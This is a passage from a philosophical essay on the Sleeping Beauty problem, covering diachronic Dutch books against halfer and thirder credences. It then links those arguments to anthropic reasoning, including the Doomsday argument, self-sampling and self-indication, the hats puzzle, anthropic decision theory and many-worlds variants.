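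According to Milano, Hitchcock's Dutch book does not contradict Lewis's result about conditionalization, because that result concerns one bet before a piece of news and one after it, while Hitchcock's requires a third bet after tails. Conditionalizing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for avoiding every Dutch book.

This explanation doesn't cover Draper and Pust's Dutch book, which has only two bets. The trouble there is that Beauty hears "Monday" whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the second bet always takes place. Someone who bets on a die and then hears that it shows an odd number might have heard "even" instead, in which case the second bet would not have taken place. Milano's conclusion still holds. A thirder conditionalizes on the same announcement and loses nothing, which suggests that the fault lies in the halfer's waking credences.

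### The double halfer's way out

Conitzer notes that Draper and Pust's Dutch book does not work against a double halfer, because her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. The usual way to defend this without making her certain beforehand that it is Monday is to deny that she should conditionalize on the day.

Briggs credits Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham with pointing out that Elga and Lewis both wrongly assume that she should. Under Briggs's Halfer Rule, Beauty eliminates every possible course of events that her evidence excludes, then scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1 and keep the same ratios.

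The reason for the rule was that self-locating beliefs go out of date, but that doesn't obviously apply when Beauty is told that it is Monday. Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, distinguishes between changing a belief about the time because its truth has changed as time passed and discovering something that was already true. It has been Monday since Beauty woke, so she has made a discovery. None of her beliefs about the day has gone out of date, so she has no reason of that kind to avoid conditionalizing.

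Pust later offered a more radical reason in a 2012 paper, whose argument Ackermans (2024) sets out in *Sleeping Beauty*. Suppose that "it is raining now", thought at noon, expresses a different proposition from the same words at 12:05, and that each proposition is available only at its own moment. Then nobody could have a credence conditional on the 12:05 proposition before 12:05, so nobody could conditionalize on it. Pust argues that the same difficulty arises on all three main accounts of beliefs about the present. Ackermans replies that "today" can refer to a whole day. The thought "today is Monday" is then the same at noon as at 12:05, so Beauty can be unsure of it at noon and learn it five minutes later.

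Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, lists Pust's 2012 paper as a defence of double halfing. If that is right, Pust, who built the new book for 1/3 with Draper, later rejected a step that its argument against double halfers needs. The argument about propositions does not establish 1/2 by itself, since it would prevent everyone from using the rule. It also fits Pust's other work. Pust (2013), in *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge*, recalls his objection to the thirder Terence Horgan that Beauty cannot update on knowing that she is awake now, because the probability of that knowledge could never have been less than 1.

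A double halfer is not safe from every Dutch book either. The bookmaker can use Hitchcock's bets but move the Sunday bet to Monday, after Beauty is told what day it is. Her credence in heads is still 1/2, so she loses the same $5 even though she placed no bets before the experiment. But this book again includes the waking ticket, which an evidential double halfer would refuse.

### Two coins

Conitzer has a case against the Halfer Rule that doesn't depend on betting. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, with amnesia in between. On Monday they show her the first coin and on Tuesday the second. She can't tell the coins apart, so seeing one doesn't reveal the day. If she wakes and sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

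Beauty's credence that the coins match ought to be 1/2, because seeing one fair coin on its own gives no information about whether the other matches it. But if she sees heads, she rules out only the case of two tails under the Halfer Rule. The three remaining cases (two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads) get 1/3 each, and the coins match only in the first. By symmetry, the result is the same if she sees tails, so she knows on Sunday that her credence in a match will drop to 1/3 whatever she sees.

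If someone then tells her the day, the probability returns to its earlier value. Suppose she has seen heads and learns that it is Monday. The first coin must have landed heads, and the second is equally likely to be heads or tails.

| Credence that the coins match | Halfer Rule | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After seeing a coin | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| After also learning the day | 1/2 | 1/2 |

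The thirder gets 1/2 in the middle row because two of the four possible heads wakings belong to the case of two heads. The halfer's second jump is especially hard to justify, since she stays awake throughout it and forgets nothing. A causal decision theorist who follows the Halfer Rule would also lose $5 at every waking, because she would sell a ticket for $10 after seeing the coin, then buy it back for $15 after learning the day. The ticket pays $30 on a match.

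Conitzer looks for a better rule and considers having Beauty treat her present waking as a random draw from all the wakings that actually occur. Seeing heads is then certain if both coins landed heads and has a probability of 1/2 if only one did, so her credence in two heads is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2), or 1/2, as it should be. But in the original experiment the rule gives Lewis's answer. A waking drawn at random is certain to be Monday's after heads and has a 1/2 chance of being Monday's after tails, so learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3. The rule therefore handles the two-coin case but leaves her open to Draper and Pust's Dutch book. Conitzer's own objection is that, in a case of John Pittard's, the rule leads two people with the same information to different credences.

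### Today's coin

Michael Titelbaum found another problem for double halfers in 2012. In his version, the researchers toss a coin on Monday to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, and toss a coin again on Tuesday, with no effect on her wakings. He asks what Beauty's credence should be, when she wakes, that *today's* coin will land heads.

A halfer who splits tails evenly assigns 1/2 to heads-Monday, where today's coin is certain to land heads, and 1/4 to tails-Tuesday, where it has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Her credence that today's coin lands heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, while a thirder's is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The halfer would still think heads more likely than tails if the researchers let her toss the coin herself. Lewisian halfers also get 5/8, but they already accept strange credences about untossed coins. Titelbaum thinks the result embarrasses double halfers in particular,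 because their main motive is that facts about sleeping and waking shouldn't move anyone's credence that a fair coin lands heads away from 1/2.

Pust replied in 2023 that the embarrassment isn't peculiar to them. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, reconstructs the reply. It concerns direct inference, the practice of setting one's credence equal to a known chance. Applied to today's coin, direct inference gives 1/2. But Beauty can also apply it to three scenarios:

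- Only one toss falls on a day when she is awake, and it lands heads (chance 1/2).
- Two tosses fall on waking days, one heads and one tails (chance 1/4).
- Two tosses fall on waking days, both tails (chance 1/4).

In the first scenario today's coin certainly lands heads, and in the second it may land heads, so her credence is above 1/2. Pust concludes that everyone has to explain why one of these inferences fails.

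Ackermans answers that thirders can explain it. The first scenario occurs exactly when Monday's coin lands heads, so giving it 1/2 on waking assumes what thirders deny. Thirders can also explain why direct inference fails for Monday's coin. When Beauty wakes, she learns that either it is Monday or Monday's coin landed tails, and learning this raises the probability of tails, provided the statement wasn't already certain. A double halfer must instead hold that direct inference works for Monday's coin and fails for the coin in her hand, and nobody has yet given a reason to think so.

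Ackermans has the stronger argument in this exchange, although one part of Titelbaum's charge may not apply to Pust. According to Ackermans, Pust seems to base double halfing on how credences should change over time, not on direct inference. If so, Pust would not be going against his own motive for the view, but he would still have to accept the 5/8.

### Holding on to 2/3

A Lewisian halfer can instead keep her 2/3 credence in heads and deny that it is a mistake. Lewis admitted that the figure was puzzling. He explained it by treating the announcement as evidence about the future, which would allow Beauty's credence to differ from the coin's chance. But Beauty knew on Sunday that the announcement was coming. If it supports heads, it is hard to see why she should have been willing to bet on tails at even money then.

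Amnesia prevents Beauty from updating in the ideal way, so Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks which way of updating would maximize the expected accuracy of her beliefs. As Ackermans explains the method, Beauty chooses a rule on Sunday and averages its accuracy over the next occasions when she will use it. There is one such occasion after heads, with a weight of 1/2, and there are two after tails, with a weight of 1/4 each. The most accurate credences match those weights and are the same as Lewis's. If she added up the accuracy of the occasions instead of averaging it, all three would have equal weight and she would be a thirder.

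Ackermans objects that the averages depend on details that shouldn't matter. Schwarz's researchers erase Beauty's memory only after tails. In Lewis's version they also erase her memory of Monday after heads, so her Wednesday waking becomes a second occasion for the Sunday rule. The weight of heads-Monday drops to 1/4, and the method gives 1/3. In Elga's version, where they erase Tuesday as well, it gives 3/7. If they wake her on a million days after tails, erase her memory of each day, and tell her the date every time except on the first two days, then by this method she should be about 99.9998% sure of heads when she wakes on Monday.

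Averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart removes these differences and restores 1/2 in every version. But she also has reason to care how accurate she will be after the announcement. Using the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, Ackermans gives this later accuracy equal weight and finds that the best waking credence is about 0.42, which neither Lewis nor anyone else proposes.

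The same paper contains an argument that Lewis's position is inconsistent. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream each morning before the researchers decide whether to wake her, and that they erase Monday from her memory however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has learned nothing about the coin since Sunday, so her credence in heads is 1/2. It could be Monday or Tuesday, so her credence in heads-Monday is some smaller number *x*. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-Tuesday. She conditionalizes, and her credence in heads becomes *x*/(*x* + 1/2), which is less than 1/2. If she considered the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, *x* was 1/4 and her credence in heads is now 1/3, as thirders hold.

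A Lewisian reaches 2/3 by conditionalizing on a discovery of this kind, so she can't easily refuse to conditionalize here. She could object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that a dream contains no evidence about the coin, and asks why having one should change what Beauty ought to believe after she wakes.

The argument fails for Draper and Pust's version of the experiment, in which, as in Schwarz's, Beauty loses her memory only after tails. If she dreamed on the Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday. A dreamer with no memory of Monday can therefore already rule out heads-Tuesday, so waking tells her nothing new, and Ackermans accepts that the argument fails here. A Lewisian halfer could defend her view for this version alone, but she would have to explain why a drug given on Monday night would affect what Beauty should believe on Monday morning. Draper and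 Pust's bookmaker would still take her $5, because his bets are over before anyone gives her the drug.

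## What the bets show about anthropic reasoning

Beauty has to reason about a coin from the fact that she is awake and what she knows about the day. In anthropic reasoning, people similarly draw conclusions about the world from the fact that they exist and their position in it. Bostrom (2002) introduces the subject in *Anthropic Bias* with the example of a fishing net. Someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, learns nothing about smaller fish if her net can't hold them. Our existence can bias our evidence in the same way. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but this doesn't show that it evolves easily, because anyone who considers the question must come from a planet where it evolved.

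Disagreement begins when rival theories imply different numbers of observers. Bostrom named two rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were a random draw from the observers who actually exist, so each possible world keeps the probability an outsider would give it, however many observers it contains. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were a random draw from all the observers who might exist, so a world with twice as many observers gets twice the weight.

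Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, applies the self-sampling and self-indication rules to Beauty, counting each waking as an observer. Self-sampling keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and divides the rest between the two tails wakings, as Lewis did. Self-indication gives each of the three wakings a probability of 1/3, as thirders do.

### The Doomsday argument

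The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie used self-sampling to argue that humanity will probably die out sooner than we think. Olum (2000) gives an example in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. About 60 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the total will eventually be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that ordinary evidence, such as evidence about wars and asteroids, makes the two equally likely.

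Someone who considers herself a random draw from all humans now takes into account that she is among the first 200 billion. In the smaller world this was certain, but in the larger one it had a chance of only 1 in 1,000. Her credence in the smaller world becomes

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1000) = 1000/1001, or about 0.999.

She gets the same answer from her exact place in the order of births, because any particular early place is also 1,000 times more likely in the smaller world. Even if she had started with only 1% credence in the smaller world, it would rise to 91%.

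Olum rejects this conclusion and defends self-indication. The larger world contains 1,000 times as many people, so before considering her place in history, a person should think she is 1,000 times more likely to live there. Learning that she came early exactly cancels this advantage, and her credence returns to 1/2.

The Doomsday argument has the same form as Lewis's move to 2/3. If the researchers wake Beauty *n* times after tails, a self-sampler who learns that it is the first day has credence *n*/(*n* + 1) in heads. That is 2/3 for two wakings and about 0.999 for a thousand.

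| Credence in the world with fewer observers | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, before she learns the day | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Beauty, once told it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A human, before considering her place in history | 1/2 | about 0.001 |
| A human, once she knows she is early | about 0.999 | 1/2 |

Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, draws this parallel explicitly. He argues that thirders should consider the Doomsday argument ineffective, and that halfers, whom he thinks are wrong, should agree that doom is imminent. He reaches the thirder's results without the self-indication assumption. On his account, our ordinary estimates of the risk of extinction already take into account that we live now, so someone who forgot the date would have to change them drastically, and relearning the date would only restore them. He says essentially the same of Beauty,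 who loses track of the day and then learns it again.

His verdict on halfers applies to Lewis but not to double halfers. Both possible worlds contain a first 200 billion people, so Briggs's Halfer Rule eliminates neither and leaves the credence in each at 1/2. A person can therefore reject the Doomsday argument without being a thirder.

Hitchcock and Paul Bartha wrote about the Doomsday argument in 1999, five years before Hitchcock published his bets. They accepted that, given that we exist, our living now is evidence for an early end to humanity. But Olum lists them among the defenders of self-indication, the view that our existing at all is evidence for a long future. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* groups their reply with an earlier one by Dieks and describes this kind of reasoning as closely aligned with the thirder's answer. So Hitchcock's views on the two problems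 fit together, but this doesn't show that his bets refute the Doomsday argument.

### Betting before birth

Draper and Pust's abstract does not mention Doomsday, but their kind of Dutch book extends easily to a Beauty who wakes a thousand times after tails. On Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails. If she follows Lewis, her credence in heads is 1000/1001 once she knows that it is the first day, so she then pays $29.97 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. She loses $14.97 however the coin lands.

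A person who accepts the Doomsday argument need not be equally inconsistent. A thought experiment by Olum helps explain why. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. In one version, she picks the occupants at random from a large pool of volunteers. Being picked makes tails about 99% likely, and finding oneself in one of the first ten rooms brings that probability back to 1/2. In the other version, the experimenter guarantees one volunteer a place and assigns her a room at random. This volunteer learns nothing about the coin from being picked. If she finds herself in one of the first ten rooms, her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to about 99%.

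Olum expects everyone to agree about both versions. The guaranteed volunteer's credence rises even more than a Lewisian halfer's does on Monday, yet she is rational. A bookmaker can't exploit the rise, because if the coin landed tails, she has only a 1% chance of getting a low room, so he usually won't be able to offer his second bet. Beauty, by contrast, is certain to learn that it is Monday, so he can always offer it to her.

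People who accept the Doomsday argument see themselves as guaranteed volunteers, who would have existed in either world and could have come early or late. Olum objects that this can't be true of everybody. The experimenter has room for only ten people after heads, so she can guarantee places to at most ten. Most of the thousand people she picks after tails must therefore have started with different information. Human beings don't differ in this way. This is a good objection, but it does not depend on bets.

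The bets show little about the Doomsday case because nothing in it corresponds to Sunday. Nobody bets on the size of the human race before her own birth, then learns when she was born and bets again with the same money. Draper and Pust's Dutch book needs one person who does all of this. If we imagine someone who bets before she knows her place in history, self-sampling puts her in the same position as the guaranteed volunteer, so she is safe from the Dutch book.

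Olum also has an argument that doesn't involve betting. Suppose that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but leave survivors. Humanity resolves to colonise space, and so produce an enormous number of descendants, only if the star explodes. By Doomsday reasoning, the explosion is now unlikely, because it would put us among the first tiny fraction of humans. The plan would even lower the probability of an explosion that had already happened but whose effects hadn't reached us. Olum considers this absurd, and the example challenges the Doomsday argument more directly than a Dutch book does.

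### Bets across a group

One might try to replace Sunday's Beauty with a group who share their winnings. *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2010) examines a Dutch book of this kind. Three players each receive a white or black hat at random, in the dark. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so the group will pay a bookmaker $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the colours differ. Then the lights come on, and each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and her credence that the colours differ is now 1/2. The bookmaker offers to buy a similar ticket from one player for $2.

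| | Colours differ | All the same |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket, bought for $3 | +$1 | −$3 |
| Second ticket, sold for $2 | −$2 | +$2 |
| Group's total | −$1 | −$1 |

The players appear certain to lose $1, although each has sensible credences. But suppose that they all want the group to do well, and that Alice sees two white hats. If her own is also white, the other two players also see matching hats, and the sale will go through without her if they are willing to sell. If hers is black, she is the only possible seller and will cost the group $2, so she should not offer to sell. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that if the players can't coordinate beforehand, the only strategy that all three can rationally share is never to offer the second ticket.

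The bookmaker could raise his price to $2.67, which would still guarantee him 33 cents if somebody sold. Each player who sees matching hats would then volunteer with probability of about 0.29, so he couldn't count on a sale. In both versions, the players' bets differ from their credences even though nobody has made a mistake about probability.

If the players instead care only about their own winnings, the book may succeed, but Bovens and Rabinowicz do not find this very worrying. Groups of self-interested people often do badly, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarly, people who each bet their own money on the future of humanity could together lose a lot without any of them being inconsistent.

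Beauty's case differs from the hats puzzle because her ticket is available at every waking, whichever way the coin landed. Bovens and Rabinowicz prefer a credence of 1/3 with causal decision theory, but admit that one could call the choice between this and Lewis's credences with evidential decision theory a "stalemate". Draper and Pust's Monday bet breaks the stalemate, since it can be used to Dutch-book a Lewisian halfer who follows either causal or evidential decision theory. Bovens and Rabinowicz cite Draper and Pust's paper for a version of Elga's argument for 1/3, but do not use the Monday bet.

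### Decisions without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong thinks the arguments over betting show that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. He proposes to work out what Beauty should do from the coin's ordinary 50% chance, the fact that she will decide the same way at each waking, and what she cares about.

Suppose Beauty can buy, at every waking and for *x* pounds, a coupon that pays £1 on tails. If she wants to maximise her total winnings, buying is worth (1/2) × 2(1 − *x*) − (1/2)*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she will pay up to about 67 pence. If she regards her wakings as separate people and wants to maximise their average winnings, buying is worth (1/2)(1 − *x*) − (1/2)*x* = 1/2 − *x*, so she will pay only up to 50 pence. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but they needn't disagree about any probability.

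Armstrong objects that Hitchcock and Briggs assume, without saying so, how much Beauty cares at each waking about her winnings at the others. The assumption is natural when one woman keeps all the winnings. It is less natural in the incubator version, where there is no Beauty on Sunday and a coin toss determines whether one or two people are created. Two strangers in separate rooms may not care about each other's winnings.

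Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this reasoning to people who aren't identical. They may treat their decisions as linked if believing in the link would make it true. He applies the theory to Doomsday by comparing two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives to reach the larger population, and the other pays £1 on an unrelated event of the same probability. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the second coupon, because £1 raises the average more when there are fewer people. With Olum's populations and a probability of 1/2, she values the second coupon about 500 times as highly as the first. Her choice comes from her values, although it makes her look as if she expects doom.

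Armstrong treats the main objection to self-indication in the same way. Bostrom imagines a presumptuous philosopher who must choose between two theories that fit the physics equally well, one with a trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion trillion. Self-indication makes the philosopher almost certain of the larger universe before anyone does an experiment, and willing to bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong says these odds are reasonable if the philosopher wants to maximise the total winnings of all the philosophers who reason alike, since the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many of them. He says a selfish philosopher should instead bet at even odds.

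This approach explains why people bet differently, but it does not tell them what to believe. A physicist may want to know how large the universe is even if she never bets on it. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) addresses belief directly by revising the principle for matching credences to known chances. The revised principle covers Sleeping Beauty and also blocks the Doomsday argument.

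Armstrong also claims that Dutch books fail to distinguish self-sampling from self-indication. That is plausible for waking bets, but he does not consider Draper and Pust's book. A Beauty who averages over her wakings would, like a Lewisian halfer, pay $20 on Monday for a ticket that pays $30 on heads, because after tails she counts Monday's $20 loss as an average loss of $10. Averaging makes sense if Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty are separate people with separate money, but if they share an account, they lose the whole $20. Draper and Pust's book therefore counts against Lewis's credences for an ordinary Beauty, who has one account and remembers Sunday on Monday.

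### Beauty in many worlds

The number of purses also matters in a dispute about quantum mechanics. On Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. An observer can be certain that every outcome will occur and still ask which branch she will find herself in.

In 2007 Peter Lewis (not David Lewis) compared the original experiment with a quantum variant. If a first quantum coin lands tails, the researchers toss a second to decide whether to wake Beauty on Monday or Tuesday. On the many-worlds interpretation, both wakings occur, but in different branches. The usual quantum probabilities give heads 1/2 and each tails waking 1/4. Peter Lewis argued that Beauty's evidence is the same in all relevant respects in both experiments, so supporters of many worlds should also answer 1/2 in the original. He preferred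 1/3 in the original and considered the conflict a problem for many worlds.

Peterson (2011), in *Qeauty and the books*, replies that diachronic Dutch books support the thirder's answer in the original experiment but the usual quantum answer in the variant. Hitchcock's bets show how this can happen. In the original experiment, a halfer buys a losing ticket at each of the two wakings after tails and bears both losses. In the variant, each branch contains only one waking, so she finishes $5 behind after heads and $5 ahead in both tails branches.

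A thirder is now the one who loses money, $5 in every branch. The bookmaker can use the bets against thirders that Hitchcock rejected, because he can now offer the second ticket at every waking without knowing the day.

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* mentions another attempt to remove the conflict, in which Hallakoun, Groisman and Vaidman use a single quantum coin. They give equal weight to heads and tails on each of the two days, remove the Tuesday after heads because Beauty sleeps through it, and reach 1/3. Zhang replies that quantum weights belong to worlds, not days, and that the answer should be 1/2 because one toss produces two worlds with a weight of 1/2 each.

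Zhang also accepts Peter Lewis's comparison and answers 1/2 in both experiments. He grants that the second toss produces an extra world, but thinks this doesn't affect Beauty's credences. It does affect the bets, because in the original experiment the same woman pays for both tails wakings. If Dutch books are any guide to credence, as Peterson assumes, Zhang needs a reason to ignore that difference.
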